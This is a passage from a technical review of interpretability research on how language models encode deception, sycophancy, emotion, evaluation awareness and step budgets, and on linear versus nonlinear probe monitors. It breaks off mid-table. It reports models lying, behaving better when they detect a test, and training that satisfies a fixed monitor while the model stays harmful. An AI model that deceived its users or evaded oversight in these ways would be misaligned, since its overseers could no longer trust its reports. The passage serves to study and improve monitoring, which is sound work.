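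The number of directions is weak evidence about curvature. A variable encoded on a flat circle is curved but spans only two dimensions, so removing two independent directions in that plane deletes it completely. Conversely, 100 directions can all come from straight-line differences between two classes.

### Whether kinds of lying differ

Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026) argue in *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* that general and specialised truth directions coexist. They trained linear probes on five kinds of statement: definitions, empirical facts, logical inferences, facts within fiction and ethical judgements. In Llama 3.3 70B, a probe trained on any one kind worked well on the others. But these probes mostly failed, with AUCs of about 0.55, on sycophantic lies, in which the model abandons its own answer to agree with the user.

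They also failed on a data set in which the model is told to pretend to be dishonest and true statements are labeled as lies because they violate that instruction. Probes trained on this data did worse than chance on ordinary statements, with an AUC of about 0.28. The reversed labels could explain part of this, since a probe that has learned to score true statements as lies will do the same on other data.

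One probe trained on all the domains performed well on all of them, so poor transfer between two domains doesn't rule out a shared direction. As with negation, a probe trained on one domain may mix the shared direction with others that work only in that domain.

The angle between two probes can also exaggerate how much they differ. Suppose that activations have a variance of 100 in the first entry and 0.01 in the second. The probes h₁ + h₂ and h₁ − h₂ have perpendicular weight vectors, but their scores are almost identical because h₂ hardly varies. Ying and colleagues therefore weight the comparison by the covariance matrix Σ of the test data:

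w_A·Σw_B / √((w_A·Σw_A)(w_B·Σw_B)).

This is the correlation between the two probes' scores. In the example it is 0.9998, while the ordinary cosine is zero. Across pairs of data sets, it predicted how well a probe transferred with an R² of 0.98, compared with 0.56 for the ordinary cosine. The high R² is partly expected, because a probe trained on the test domain separates it almost perfectly, so any score that correlates strongly with that probe's will also do well.

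To look for specialised directions, they removed four general ones and trained new probes, each on a single domain. Each probe still worked on its own domain, but its accuracy on other domains fell towards chance. A single mean difference shared by all domains could produce several general directions, as in the toy model, but it couldn't easily produce directions that work in only one domain. In steering experiments, the specialised directions increased the model's confidence in correct answers, while the general direction slightly reduced performance. The best direction for detecting lies in general may therefore be a poor one for making a model more truthful.

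The training that turns a base model into a chat model may make its representations of some kinds of lying less alike. Probes for ordinary truth reached an AUC of 0.74 on sycophantic lies in the base versions of Llama 8B and 70B, but only 0.59 and 0.62 in the chat versions. Ying and colleagues suggest that this change in geometry could help explain why chat models are more sycophantic, although the correlation doesn't show which causes the other.

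*One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (Natarajan, Jain and colleagues, 2026) varied the training prompts instead of the statements. Each probe was trained to distinguish activations for the same factual statement under an honest and a dishonest instruction. Some instructions described a specific kind of deception, such as concealment, exaggeration or lying under pressure. In Gemma 2 9B, probes trained with the standard instruction had an average AUC of 0.689 over ten data sets. The best single alternative instruction raised the average to 0.721, and choosing the best instruction for each data set raised it to 0.797.

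The last figure overstates practical performance, because the researchers chose each instruction after seeing the test results. Picking the highest of many noisy scores would raise the average even if all the probes measured the same thing. Some instructions do fit their data sets, though. Instructions about lying under pressure raised the AUC from 0.374 to 0.697 on a data set in which prompts press the model to contradict facts it knows. Linear probes trained directly on each data set reached at least 0.993 on nine of the ten, so one direction was nearly always enough within a data set.

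Some of the differences between these directions may come from the training data rather than from deception. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (2026) compares eight earlier linear probes for truth, lies or deception, and treats their training data as the biggest difference between them. One was trained on yes and no answers to a single question, "Are you a helpful AI?", and another on almost 130,000 responses. Training data can also make a probe seem more general than it is. In *Rift* (2026), a probe trained on a 1.5-billion-parameter model's lies about geography perfectly detected its lies about science and history, but the paper warns that the probe may have learned the template that all the examples shared.

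A stricter test holds the words constant. Al Zami, Shanaz and colleagues (2026), in *The Geometry of Lies*, used replies that consist only of "I do not know the answer." The reply is a lie if the model has shown that it knows the answer and honest otherwise. They compared two kinds of direction:

- A persona direction is the difference between the mean activations when the model plays deceptive characters and when it plays honest ones.
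- A knowledge direction is the difference between the mean activations for questions that the model can answer and questions that nobody can, with the same scripted denial after each.

Persona directions generalised well across other kinds of lie on three of four models. But on the identical denials, the three main persona directions did no better than random directions in Llama and Qwen, and only one of them clearly did better in Mistral. They seem to track the wording of a denial more than whether it is true. The knowledge direction separated lies from honest denials in two models, narrowly in a third, and not in the fourth.

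This suggests that playing a dishonest character and denying something one knows have partly different linear signatures. The evidence for the knowledge direction also has a weakness, because a text classifier could tell the answerable questions from the unanswerable ones 95% of the time. Al Zami and colleagues built a second version of the direction from matched pairs of questions. The classifier could still tell these questions apart 86% of the time, but the new direction met all the criteria they had set beforehand.

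### Why several directions are not a curve

*Telling FIBS* (Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues, 2026) cites the findings on multiple deception directions as a reason to use more expressive probes and richer data. Richer data is the obvious response when probes learn only part of the problem. More expressive probes can help too, but they would help even if every direction were straight.

Suppose that there are four kinds of lie and that each moves the activation 4 units along its own perpendicular direction, with noise of standard deviation 1 in every direction. A probe for one kind detects it with an AUC of 0.998. A single linear probe that treats all four kinds equally must point between the four directions. Each lie moves the activation only 2 units along that probe's direction, so its AUC is 0.92. Taking the highest score from four separate probes gives an AUC of about 0.99. Because the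 maximum is a nonlinear function, this example shows that a nonlinear detector can outperform a single linear probe even when no variable lies on a curve.

The same caution applies to *Beyond Liars' Bench* (2026), which uses a polynomial probe to test whether detecting deception requires nonlinear combinations. If that probe does better than a linear one, this could be because there are several separate kinds of lie, or because of an interaction like the one between truth and negation.

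Showing that refusal lies on a curve would require an ordered set of intermediate states. For example, people could grade a model's responses as full help, help with a warning, partial help or refusal. The mean activations for these grades would have to follow a curved path in that order, including on new topics.

Noise alone can make a straight path appear bent. With 4,096 dimensions, noise of standard deviation 1 in each, and 100 examples per grade, the middle of three equally spaced means would typically lie about 7.8 units from the midpoint of the other two even if the true path were straight. Measuring the bend separately in two halves of the examples helps distinguish a real bend from noise. A real bend should point in roughly the same direction in both halves, whereas bends produced by independent noise would be nearly perpendicular.

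The intermediate states also have to exist in individual activations. If a model fully helps with a borderline request half the time and refuses the other half, the average activation lies between those for helping and refusing, but the model may never be in an intermediate state. For example, Gupta and colleagues found little sign of states between two weekdays.

The other requirement is that steering along the path works. Moving the intrinsic coordinate from "full help" to "help with a warning" should make the model add warnings, without making it less coherent or changing its response to unrelated requests. This should work better than moving the same activation along a straight line between the two ends of the path. Vu and Nguyen obtained hesitant and partial answers by rotating activations through a plane, but they chose the angles themselves. Their result would be evidence for a curve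 if the unsteered model's activations before such answers lay at the corresponding angles.

Deception is harder to grade because white lies, exaggerations, partial truths and outright lies are different kinds of statement, and people may not agree on how to order them. A more promising scale might be how strongly the model believes the opposite of what it asserts. One could estimate this by asking it the same question many times without pressure to lie.

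## Traits, confidence, counts and time as possible curved variables

Many properties that matter for safety come in degrees, such as an agent's confidence or the number of steps it has left. Researchers need labelled examples at many levels to learn the shape of such a variable, so it helps to have a criterion for choosing which variables to study first.

### When to suspect a curve

A variable is most likely to be curved when it has many ordered values that the model must distinguish, values that form a cycle, or several dimensions that interact. Yes-or-no judgements are the least likely to be curved.

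How many values a straight line can usefully represent depends on the noise. Suppose a model can spread a variable over a straight segment of length 2, with noise of standard deviation 0.1 along it. Five evenly spaced values would be five standard deviations apart, so later layers could easily distinguish them. Eleven values would be two standard deviations apart, and 150 values only 0.13, which is too close for later layers to distinguish them reliably.

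In the known cases, variables curve if they are cyclic or have many values, and the others mostly lie close to a line. Character counts, years and two-digit numbers have a hundred or so values, and weekdays and months are cyclic. In the study of ordinal variables, table columns and bracket depths, with at most 11 values, lay almost on a line, but indentation did not, although it had only six levels.

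The condition about interacting dimensions is the least reliable. Truth and negation interact within a flat plane, although the mean and spread that Llama infers from a list of numbers interact and need a curved surface. Jafari and colleagues compared their context-dependent steering with ordinary steering vectors for 150 concepts in six models. The two methods agreed more on changes of language or output format than on the framing of an argument, which depends more on context. This loosely fits the condition, but they averaged each concept's effect over prompts before comparing, and they note that low agreement doesn't rule out a different fixed direction.

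These cases are also a lenient test of the criterion, because it is partly based on them and because researchers tend to look for curves where they expect to find them.

### Sycophancy

Removing sycophancy entirely could make a model reject valid opinions, so a way to adjust it gradually would be useful. *PCA-guided Activation Scaling for Monotonic Bidirectional Control over LLM Sycophancy* (Chen, Feng and colleagues, 2026) tests whether existing methods can do this. The experiments used Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct and Gemma-2-9B-IT on three data sets, covering claims about language-processing tasks, requests for feedback, and mathematics problems. An answer counted as sycophantic if it matched the user's suggestion and honest if it was the unbiased option.

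To find the relevant activations, they built 200 pairs of prompts from multiple-choice questions. Both prompts in a pair end with the answer "(A)". In the sycophantic prompt, the user favours option A. In the honest prompt, the user favours another option, and A is the option the model chose when it saw no user opinion.

The table gives the largest change each method achieved, in percentage points, averaged over the nine combinations of model and data set. The last column is the rank correlation between the steering setting and the outcome, where 1 means that the outcome rises every time the setting is raised.

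| Method | Honesty up | Honesty down | Sycophancy down | Sycophancy up | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rotation to a fixed angle | 2.2 | 11.8 | 2.0 | 13.2 | −0.29 |
| Adding the mean difference | 8.2 | 15.5 | 13.2 | 11.4 | −0.12 |
| Conceptor (a soft projection) | 4.0 | 6.7 | 9.6 | 5.6 | −0.23 |
| Examples in the prompt | 11.7 | 6.3 | 13.4 | 5.0 | 0.46 |
| Their own method | 13.5 | 18.0 | 15.4 | 14.5 | 0.92 |

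Rotation raised honesty by only 2.2 points on average. Chen and colleagues explain that the method rotates every activation to the same angle regardless of the input, which works for a binary behaviour like refusal but not for one that varies by degree.

Their detailed results only partly support this. In Gemma, rotation produced graded behaviour. Honesty on the claims rose from 4.9% at 30° to 7.3%, 12.2%, 24.4% and 34.1% as the angle increased to 150° in steps of 30°. It also rose from 3.7% at −30° to 14.6% at −90°. As with refusal, we would expect this if behaviour depends only on the component along one direction, here the sycophancy direction at 0°. This regular pattern counts as a failure under a rank correlation over the whole range from −90° to 150°.

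By the formula, 0° should be the most sycophantic setting, but the result labelled 0° probably shows the unrotated model. Honesty there was 39.0%, the same as without steering, and the average gain of 2.2 points uses it as the baseline. The researchers also didn't test 180°, which points directly away from sycophancy. Extrapolating Gemma's results gives about 38% honesty at that angle, so it probably wouldn't have helped much. In Llama and Qwen, honesty on the claims hardly changed at any angle, perhaps because the researchers rotated activations at only one layer.

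### Scaling a subspace instead

Their own method changes the size of part of the activation:

1. Subtract the honest activation from the sycophantic one in each pair, and remove the average difference μ.
2. Apply principal component analysis to what remains, and keep 100 components for Llama and Qwen or 150 for Gemma.
3. For each token, split h − μ into the part z inside this subspace and the remainder r.
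4. Replace the activation by h′ = μ + β²z + βr.

A β above 1 should make the model more honest, and a β below 1 should make it more sycophantic. Apart from the effect of μ, the next normalisation removes the factor β that both parts share, so the intervention mainly scales the subspace part by β relative to the rest. If half of an activation's squared length lies in the subspace, a β of 1.5 raises this share to 69% and a β of 0.5 lowers it to 20%.

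The method can affect sycophancy because this share differs between honest and sycophantic prompts. In Qwen it averaged 54% for honest prompts and 46% for sycophantic ones, and the share alone separated them with an AUC of 0.94. The AUC was 0.85 in Llama and 0.83 in Gemma. A share of squared length is a quadratic score, and reversing the subspace part leaves it unchanged, although the paper calls this linear separability. The BlueDot puzzle's disc is similar, since the label there depended on distance from the centre.

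That is weak evidence of a nonlinear code for sycophancy. The researchers computed the score on the same 200 pairs that defined the subspace, and they didn't compare it with a linear probe. The sycophantic prompts also repeat the user's letter as the answer, so the score could partly reflect repetition. The subspace is flat, and the researchers didn't test whether degrees of sycophancy follow a curve within it.

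The dial is also sensitive to its settings. Changing the exponents from 2 and 1 to 1.5 and 0.5 lowered the correlation from 0.92 to 0.48, even though the subspace still grows by the same factor relative to the rest and only the overall length differs much. The correlation fell to 0.18 with a less suitable layer and to 0.09 with a different number of components. The original settings also worked on two data sets with free-form answers, where the average correlation was 0.94. On one of them, honesty in Qwen rose from 57.9% to 87.0%, though each test had only 30 examples.

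Even if sycophancy isn't encoded on a curve, one vector might not capture it, because it comes in several kinds. Chen and colleagues cite a finding by Vennemeyer and colleagues that sycophantic agreement and praise lie along different directions and can be steered separately.

### Emotion

Researchers have examined the geometry of emotion more directly than that of any other trait. In *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026) studied how emotion representations affect the behaviour of Claude Sonnet 4.5. According to *Latent Structure of Affective Representations in Large Language Models* (Choi and Weber, 2026), steering these representations influenced blackmail, sycophancy and reward hacking (exploiting flaws in how a task is scored), which makes emotion relevant to safety.

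Psychologists often describe emotions by valence (how pleasant they are) and arousal (how intense or activated they are). Strongly pleasant and strongly unpleasant emotions both tend to be intense, so a plot of arousal against valence often looks like a V with neutral states at the bottom.

Choi and Weber looked for this shape in Gemma-2-9B and Mistral-7B. They asked each model to name the emotion in Reddit comments, averaged the activations over each comment, and trained a linear classifier for every pair of emotions. They then placed the emotions on a map, with pairs further apart the easier they were to separate. The map had the expected V shape, and it matched human ratings better than chance in 36 of Gemma's 42 layers and 17 of Mistral's 32. The map for Llama-3-70B-Instruct was similar.

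They then compared two ways of drawing the map. Classical scaling approximates the direct distances between emotions, while Isomap measures distances through chains of near neighbours, so it can straighten a bend. In one dimension, Isomap kept neighbouring emotions together much better. The median improvement in trustworthiness, a score for preserving neighbourhoods, was 0.161 in Gemma and 0.127 in Mistral. In two or more dimensions the methods differed by less than 0.03, as we would expect for a V that lies in a flat plane.

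The same study divided the distance between emotions through their neighbours by the direct distance. Between the tenth and ninetieth percentiles, this ratio ranged from 1.00 to 1.80 in Gemma and from 0.80 to 1.42 in Mistral. A true path along a surface can't be shorter than the straight line between its ends, so the values below 1 must come from the method. Values above 1 can occur without a curve. If all emotions are about equally far apart, a path through a third emotion is twice as long as the direct one. Gemma's emotions may be close to this case, because the variation among 20 of them was spread over about 17 of a possible 19 dimensions. Choi and Weber conclude that the space is almost flat and that linear methods work well on it, which seems right.

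### A ring of emotions or a filled plane

Sun, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Valence-Arousal Subspace in LLMs*, report that steering vectors for emotions form a rough circle instead of a V. They computed a vector for each of 27 emotions, relative to neutral text, in Llama 3.1-8B-Instruct, Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-14B. They asked each model to rate the emotion words for valence and arousal, then found the two directions that best predicted the ratings. The circle appeared when they projected the vectors onto these directions.

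Their measure of circularity is the mean distance from the centre divided by the standard deviation of that distance. It was 4.08 in Llama, 3.13 in Qwen3-8B and 2.76 in Qwen3-14B. Points spread evenly over a filled disc would score 2.83, so only Llama's result is clearly more ring-like than a disc. The fit may also have raised these scores, because directions chosen to reproduce the ratings can reproduce a ring already present in them.

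Other work gives further reasons for caution about the ring:

- The choice of words affects the picture. *Replicating the Geometry of Emotion Representations in a Base Open-Weights Model* (2026) found 93 of 171 emotions on the unpleasant side in Gemma, but traced the imbalance to the word list. In a comparison covering 161 of the words, human ratings predicted 101 on that side, while only 88 were there.
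- *AI shares emotion with humans across languages and cultures* (2025) also found an arrangement by valence and arousal in Llama 3 and Gemma 2, but its method used emotion labels to shape the space.
- When Yamauchi and Aizawa (2026), in *Are Emotions Arranged in a Circle?*, trained text embeddings to place emotions on a circle, the result was easier to interpret but worse at fine distinctions between emotions.
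- Keeman (2026), in *Whether, Not Which*, objects that earlier studies used texts with explicit emotion words, so the representations might track those words instead of emotional meaning.

Positions inside the ring seem to be valid states, because mild emotions and neutral text should lie there. If they are, the ring describes where common emotion words lie in a plane, and steering by adding a vector shouldn't take the model off a manifold the way it can for weekdays.

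Sun and colleagues' steering results agree with this. In Llama, adding vectors along the valence direction raised or lowered the text's valence by about 0.75 on a scale from 1 to 5. Steering either way also raised arousal, by 0.49 and 0.22 respectively, as expected from the V. A user who wants to change only valence would therefore have to correct for arousal.

Adding the arousal vector also gave fairly steady control over other behaviours. At a strength of 0.30, lowering arousal increased Llama's refusal rate on harmful requests from 86.5% to 93.5%, while raising arousal reduced it to 59.5%. On a set of political questions, sycophancy fell from 78% to 61% with arousal lowered and rose to 84% with it raised. This is evidence against the claim that a single vector can't provide graded control of sycophancy, although sycophancy on a set of philosophy questions ranged only from 65% to 71%.

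But a monitor shouldn't treat arousal as a measure of willingness to comply. Sun and colleagues attribute much of the effect on refusal to individual words such as "can't" and "sorry". Freezing the scores of 21 such tokens cut refusals from 86.5% to 26.0% without any steering. So arousal steering may change which words the model uses without changing its assessment of the request.

### Evaluation awareness

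A model that can detect when it is being tested may behave better in tests than in ordinary use. By the criterion, its representation of whether it is being tested should be straight, because this is a yes-or-no judgement.

The limited evidence is consistent with a linear encoding of evaluation awareness. *Probing and Steering Evaluation Awareness of Language Models* (2025) found that a probe trained on a simple question about being in a test worked well on other data, and suggested that evaluation awareness lies in a "relatively linear subspace". *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) compared 200 real user prompts with 200 evaluation prompts. A linear probe separated them in every model, and the separation improved after supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model on example responses.

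*Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026) extended this to 35 open models from seven families. The best layer for a linear probe was typically slightly before the middle of the model. But adding the same kind of direction at one layer in three models hardly changed behaviour, moving the AUC used to measure it by at most 0.017. Curvature could cause such a failure, but so could an intervention at the wrong layer or a direction that later layers don't use.

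All this work contrasts two classes, so it can't show whether degrees of suspicion follow a line or a curve. Probe scores also may not measure the degree of suspicion. *Representational Depth of Evaluation Awareness Shifts With Scale in Open-Weight Language Models* (2026) built its directions from answer tokens but averaged its scores over prompt tokens. It warns that a higher score therefore doesn't necessarily mean that a prompt looks more like an evaluation.

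Researchers could test this directly by rewriting the same task in several steps, from a realistic request to an obvious exam question, and asking people to rate each version. They would also have to separate different kinds of test, because suspicion of a safety test and suspicion of a mathematics benchmark might have different directions, and mixing the two could look like a bend.

### Persona, confidence and severity

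Five independent persona traits fit in a flat five-dimensional space, however finely graded they are, so a persona does not meet the condition about interacting dimensions just by combining many traits. A curve or curved surface becomes likely only if the direction for one trait depends on the level of another. For example, making a friendly character more assertive might require a different change from making a hostile one more assertive.

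Existing steering results don't settle this. Curveball's gains on power-seeking and corrigibility were measured on questions with only two possible answers. On a benchmark for five broad personality traits, the context-dependent method of Jafari and colleagues and the best earlier method scored within 0.1 of each other, and all scores were above 4.8 on a scale that appears to end at 5. That leaves too little room for improvement to show whether context-dependent steering is needed. The case for a curved persona therefore rests on the criterion, and it holds only if traits interact.

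Confidence has many possible levels, but at the very end of the model it can be exactly linear. If the answer is "yes" or "no", then

log P(yes) − log P(no) = h·(u_yes − u_no),

where h is the final normalised activation and u_yes and u_no are the output vectors for the two words. A log-odds of 0 corresponds to a confidence of 50%, 2.2 to 90%, and 4.6 to 99%. A linear probe can therefore recover this kind of confidence without error. It measures the model's preference between two words, however, which may differ from its chance of being right.

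Earlier layers could still encode confidence on a curve. The closest evidence is the curve that Llama's activations follow as the spread of its predictions changes. However, Choi and Weber used an activation's distance to flat boundaries between pairs of emotions to predict whether a model had named the right emotion, with AUCs of 0.81 to 0.87. But for wrong answers, the pair included the correct emotion, which a monitor wouldn't know.

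The severity of a harm is ordered but may need only a few grades, such as minor, serious and catastrophic. A straight line can represent these, so the criterion gives only a weak reason to expect a curve. Severity is also easy to confuse with topic. If the mild examples are insults and the severe ones concern weapons, their mean activations may follow a curved path because the topic changes. A fair test would vary severity within each topic, for instance by changing the number of people at risk.

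### Remaining steps and dates

By the criterion, an agent's remaining budget is the best candidate for a curved variable. An agent with a limit on its steps or tokens may need to distinguish many values and compare the amount used with the limit, much as Claude 3.5 Haiku compares a character count with a line width. This information could be useful for monitoring because an agent might behave differently when little time is left for anyone to respond.

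If the model uses a tightly packed curve, distant values could have similar vectors, as they do for the character counter. A probe trained to distinguish the end of a task from its middle might then also respond near the beginning.

The analogy with character counting is limited, partly because text with fixed line widths is common in training data, while records of agents with step budgets are probably much rarer. If the prompt states how many steps remain, an agent might copy that number when needed instead of keeping a running count. The number helix would then be a better guide to how the count is represented than the character counter. With a budget of ten steps, the representation might be almost straight, as it was for bracket depth.

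There is better direct evidence for dates, because Modell fitted a curve to release dates. Functions of the date became easier to predict through the first half of the layers, and then the improvement levelled off, so the middle of the model would be a sensible place to try a probe. But the results for release dates don't show how a model represents the current date or the time since its training ended.

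The likely shape of a time variable also depends on the precision required. If a model only has to distinguish events before and after the end of its training data, it could reduce the date to a yes-or-no judgement. If it has to estimate how many months have passed, it needs many ordered values, which makes a curve more likely. A monitor that estimates the months since training also has to work on dates later than any in its own training data, where a linear score could level off or fall. Seasonal information could cause further errors, because Januaries a year apart share the same point on the yearly circle.

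The table sets out the candidates. The misreadings for variables without direct evidence are predictions, conditional on the variable being curved.

| Variable | Kind of values | Evidence of shape | What a linear monitor would misread | Strength of evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy | Degrees, probably of several kinds | Chen and colleagues scaled a flat subspace of 100 to 150 dimensions | Kinds of sycophancy missing from its training data | Weak for a curve; moderate for several directions |
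| Emotion | Valence and arousal, both graded | Choi and Weber found a V, and Sun and colleagues a rough ring, in a nearly flat plane | Intensity, if it reads only valence | Moderate for a plane with a mild bend; weak for a true ring |
| Persona | Several graded traits, or unordered characters | Steering results that don't test the shape | A trait whose direction depends on other traits | Criterion only, if traits interact |
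| Belief that it is being tested | Yes or no, possibly with degrees | Linear probes separate two classes in many models | Intermediate suspicion, or an unfamiliar kind of test | Good for a readable direction; none for a curve |
| Confidence | Many ordered levels | Exactly linear for two answers at the output; a related curve for the spread of predictions | Middle levels, or levels outside its training range | Indirect |
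| Severity of a harm | A few ordered grades | Inference from the number of grades | Severe cases, if it trained only on mild ones | Criterion only, and it favours a line |
| Remaining budget or steps | Many ordered counts | Analogy with character counts and numbers | The start of a task as its end | Criterion and a close analogy |
| Date relative to training or deployment | Many ordered values, with a yearly cycle | Modell found a curve for release dates | Dates later than its training range | Moderate for calendar years; criterion only for relative dates |

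## Whether nonlinear monitors catch what linear ones miss

If a linear monitor misses cases because a variable is encoded on a curved manifold, a probe with a curved decision boundary should catch some of them. But nonlinear monitors often also use more tokens, more layers or more training data than the linear ones they replace. Any of these could explain a better score, so the most informative comparisons change one thing at a time.

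### How a polynomial probe works

Oldfield, Torr and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Linear Probes*, start with a linear probe and add terms of higher degree. They first average the activations over all tokens of a prompt to get a single vector h. A full quadratic probe would then compute

s = b + w·h + Σᵢⱼ Wᵢⱼhᵢhⱼ,

with one weight for every pair of entries. For activations with 4,096 entries, the quadratic term alone would need 16.8 million weights, and a term of degree five would need about 10¹⁸. They avoid this with a low-rank form, in which each term is a weighted sum of powers of a few linear scores:

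s = b + w·h + Σₖ Σᵣ λₖᵣ(uₖᵣ·h)ᵏ.

Here k runs from 2 to the highest degree, which is 5 in the experiments, and r runs from 1 to 64. For an input with 4,096 entries, each added term has about 262,000 weights, 64 times as many as the linear probe.

Powers of linear scores can reproduce products of entries. For example,

h₁h₂ = ¼(h₁ + h₂)² − ¼(h₁ − h₂)²,

so two squared scores are enough to compute the exclusive-or of two features.

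Oldfield and colleagues train the polynomial's terms one at a time. They fit the linear part by logistic regression and freeze it. Then they train the quadratic term so that the sum of both parts classifies the prompts as well as possible, freeze that too, and continue up to degree five. Cutting the polynomial off after the linear part leaves the original linear probe. When they trained all the terms together instead, the shortened versions were unreliable.

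This design lets the probe stop early. After each term, it converts the running score to a probability, 1/(1 + e⁻ˢ), and stops if the probability is below a threshold τ or above 1 − τ. Suppose τ is 0.2 and the linear score is −0.2, which gives a probability of 45%. The probe adds the quadratic term, which raises the score to 0.6 and the probability to 65%. It then adds the cubic term, reaches a score of 1.9 and a probability of 87%, and stops. In Gemma 3 27B, early stopping often matched the full polynomial while using only slightly more weights per prompt than the linear probe.

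Early stopping could work badly for errors caused by curvature. A linear probe that extrapolates incorrectly along a curve may give a wrong answer with high confidence, and the procedure would then stop before the quadratic term could correct it.

Another claimed advantage is that the quadratic term shows how much each pair of entries adds to the score. For one plainly harmful request, the score after two terms was 18.11, but the largest contributions from single pairs were about 0.005. Oldfield and colleagues acknowledge that so many small contributions are hard to interpret.

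### Changing only the boundary

Oldfield and colleagues tested their probe on WildGuardMix, a collection of prompts labeled for harmfulness, many of which were written to get past safeguards. They held out a random fifth of the 86,800 training prompts for validation and used a separate test set of 1,725. All their probes read the same averaged activations, so differences in their scores come from the classifier. The table gives F1 scores, multiplied by 100 and averaged over five training runs. The neural network has about as many weights as the polynomial.

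| Model | Linear, validation | Polynomial, validation | Linear, test | Neural network, test | Polynomial, test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 27B | 97.83 | 98.34 | 88.03 | 88.49 | 88.86 |
| Qwen3 30B | 95.77 | 97.62 | 85.53 | 85.48 | 85.57 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 97.37 | 98.13 | 86.70 | 87.86 | 88.05 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 95.10 | 97.18 | 83.24 | 83.77 | 84.48 |

The polynomial beat the linear probe in all four models, but by only 0.04 to 1.35 points on the test set. One per cent of the test set is 17 prompts, and averaging over training runs doesn't remove the chance variation in which prompts the set contains. The paper also reports gains of up to 10% for particular categories of harm in some models, but the largest gain among many categories is probably partly due to chance. In Llama, a simpler quadratic probe scored 84.78, slightly higher than the degree-five polynomial.

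Every probe in the table scored about 9 to 13 points lower on the test set than on validation, a much larger difference than the choice of boundary made. In Qwen, the polynomial probe led by 1.85 points on validation prompts, which resemble the training data, but its lead almost disappeared on the test set.

A nonlinear boundary seems to help a little with harmful prompts. But several kinds of harm encoded along separate straight directions would also favour a nonlinear boundary, so this doesn't show that harmfulness is encoded on a curve. Averaging over tokens also makes the result harder to interpret. If half of a prompt's tokens lie at one point of a circle and half at the opposite point, their average lies at the centre, where no token lies. A probe that scores each token before averaging would be a better test of curvature.

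For deception, the benefit of a quadratic term is less consistent. *Beyond Liars' Bench* compared a linear probe (logistic regression) with a quadratic one on four kinds of lie from an existing benchmark. Most of the new training data consisted of 1,000 examples sampled from DolusChat, a set of deceptive and truthful answers. For Mistral Small 3.1 24B, the researchers used only fabrications and probed an early and a later layer. For Gemma 2 27B, they also included omissions and exaggerations and probed one later layer. Each cell gives the linear probe's AUC, then the quadratic probe's.

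| Lie in the test data | Mistral, early | Mistral, later | Gemma |
|---|---|---|---|
| False claim about itself in a persuasion game | 0.76 / 0.66 | 0.84 / 0.67 | 0.67 / 0.69 |
| Denying that it knows the user's gender | 0.40 / 0.47 | 0.56 / 0.38 | 0.51 / 0.48 |
| Wrong answer to a question about a hazardous topic | 0.64 / 0.52 | 0.31 / 0.38 | 0.48 / 0.51 |
| Denying that it has hazardous knowledge | 0.14 / 0.16 | 0.13 / 0.12 | 0.35 / 0.54 |

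The linear and quadratic probes each scored higher in six of the twelve comparisons. In five of the quadratic probe's six wins, its AUC was at most 0.54, which is close to chance or worse. In the sixth, its AUC was 0.69 and the linear probe's was 0.67. Its losses were larger, especially in Mistral's later layer, where its AUC for false claims was 0.67, compared with 0.84 for the linear probe. The researchers ran no significance tests. Overfitting could explain some of the losses, since Oldfield and colleagues warn that polynomial probes may need stronger regularisation when data is scarce.

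AUCs of 0.13 and 0.14 mean that the linear probe ranks most pairs of lies and honest answers the wrong way round. Reversing its sign would give 0.87 and 0.86. The probe may partly measure caution instead of lying. Denying hazardous knowledge resembles a refusal, while answering honestly does not, so such a probe could easily get these cases backwards. The paper suggests that lies told under this kind of pressure may be entangled with refusal and other safety behaviour. A curve could also cause the reversal if the test cases lay far enough beyond the training cases, but caution is the simpler explanation.

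To estimate how well a linear probe could do with the right training data, the researchers also trained one on half of each test set and tested it on the other half. The AUCs were 0.75 to 1.00 in Mistral and 0.61 to 0.92 in Gemma. This suggests that the straight boundary was not the main reason the transfer failed. The comparison is imperfect because the new probes also read activations at a different place, after a follow-up question asking whether the last response was deceptive.

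### Training a model against its monitor

A nonlinear boundary might matter more when the model is trained to satisfy the monitor. In *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (2026), the model generates answers, probes score its activations, and training penalises activations on the undesired side of the boundary. A second penalty keeps the model close to its original behaviour on ordinary requests.

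The researchers compared linear probes, which take a weighted sum of a model's activations, with nonlinear probes, which apply a neural network layer first. They also compared a single probe with a set of 16 that flags an activation if any member does. They trained Mistral 7B and a version of Llama 3 8B without its refusal behaviour, both of which comply with harmful requests, to be less harmful. They trained Qwen3 14B to be more honest.

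When the probes stayed fixed during training, the probe penalty fell to zero but the models remained harmful. This happened with nonlinear probes too, so a more flexible boundary didn't make a fixed monitor safe to train against. Refitting the probes after every training step worked much better. On MASK, a benchmark that checks whether a model under pressure contradicts its own stated beliefs, Qwen's honesty score rose from 0.47 to these values:

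- 0.63 with one linear probe
- 0.70 with 16 nonlinear probes
- 0.75 with 16 linear probes

The best result therefore came from combining many ordinary linear probes. Each has a straight boundary, but together the boundaries enclose a region with corners, so the detector as a whole is nonlinear. For harmfulness, 16 nonlinear probes did better than one linear probe, but the two detectors differed in both the number of probes and their shape. They had also separated harmful from benign activations about equally well before training, so the advantage came from guiding the training, not from catching more cases.

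After training, new linear probes still detected harmfulness with AUCs of 0.85 to 0.90 and dishonesty with AUCs of 0.98 to 0.99, close to the values for the original models. Training against nonlinear probes had not made these properties detectable only by nonlinear probes. These tests used held-out examples from the probes' training distribution, whose texts come from existing data sets. They show that the model still distinguishes harmful from harmless text, but not that a monitor would catch the trained model's own remaining failures.

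Although the selected models were less harmful, they explicitly refused at most 1% of harmful requests. They often changed the subject, gave useless answers or produced disrupted text instead. The honesty training didn't have this side effect.

### Reading more tokens and layers

Pooling, the step that combines scores from many tokens into one, produces some large gains that look like they come from a better boundary. Kramár and colleagues studied this while developing the Gemini probes, which detect requests for help with cyberattacks. They trained most probes only on short prompts, then tested them on short and very long ones. The table shows five of these probes. The overall error is a weighted average over nine test sets, in which a false alarm on ordinary traffic counts ten times as much as a missed attack.

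| Probe | Long attacks missed | False alarms, long ordinary prompts | False alarms, harmless security conversations | Overall error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, mean over tokens | 99.1% | 0.5% | 8.2% | 6.18% |
| Linear, highest moving average | 1.7% | 13.6% | 75.4% | 8.63% |
| Attention | 87.9% | 0.0% | 3.3% | 3.53% |
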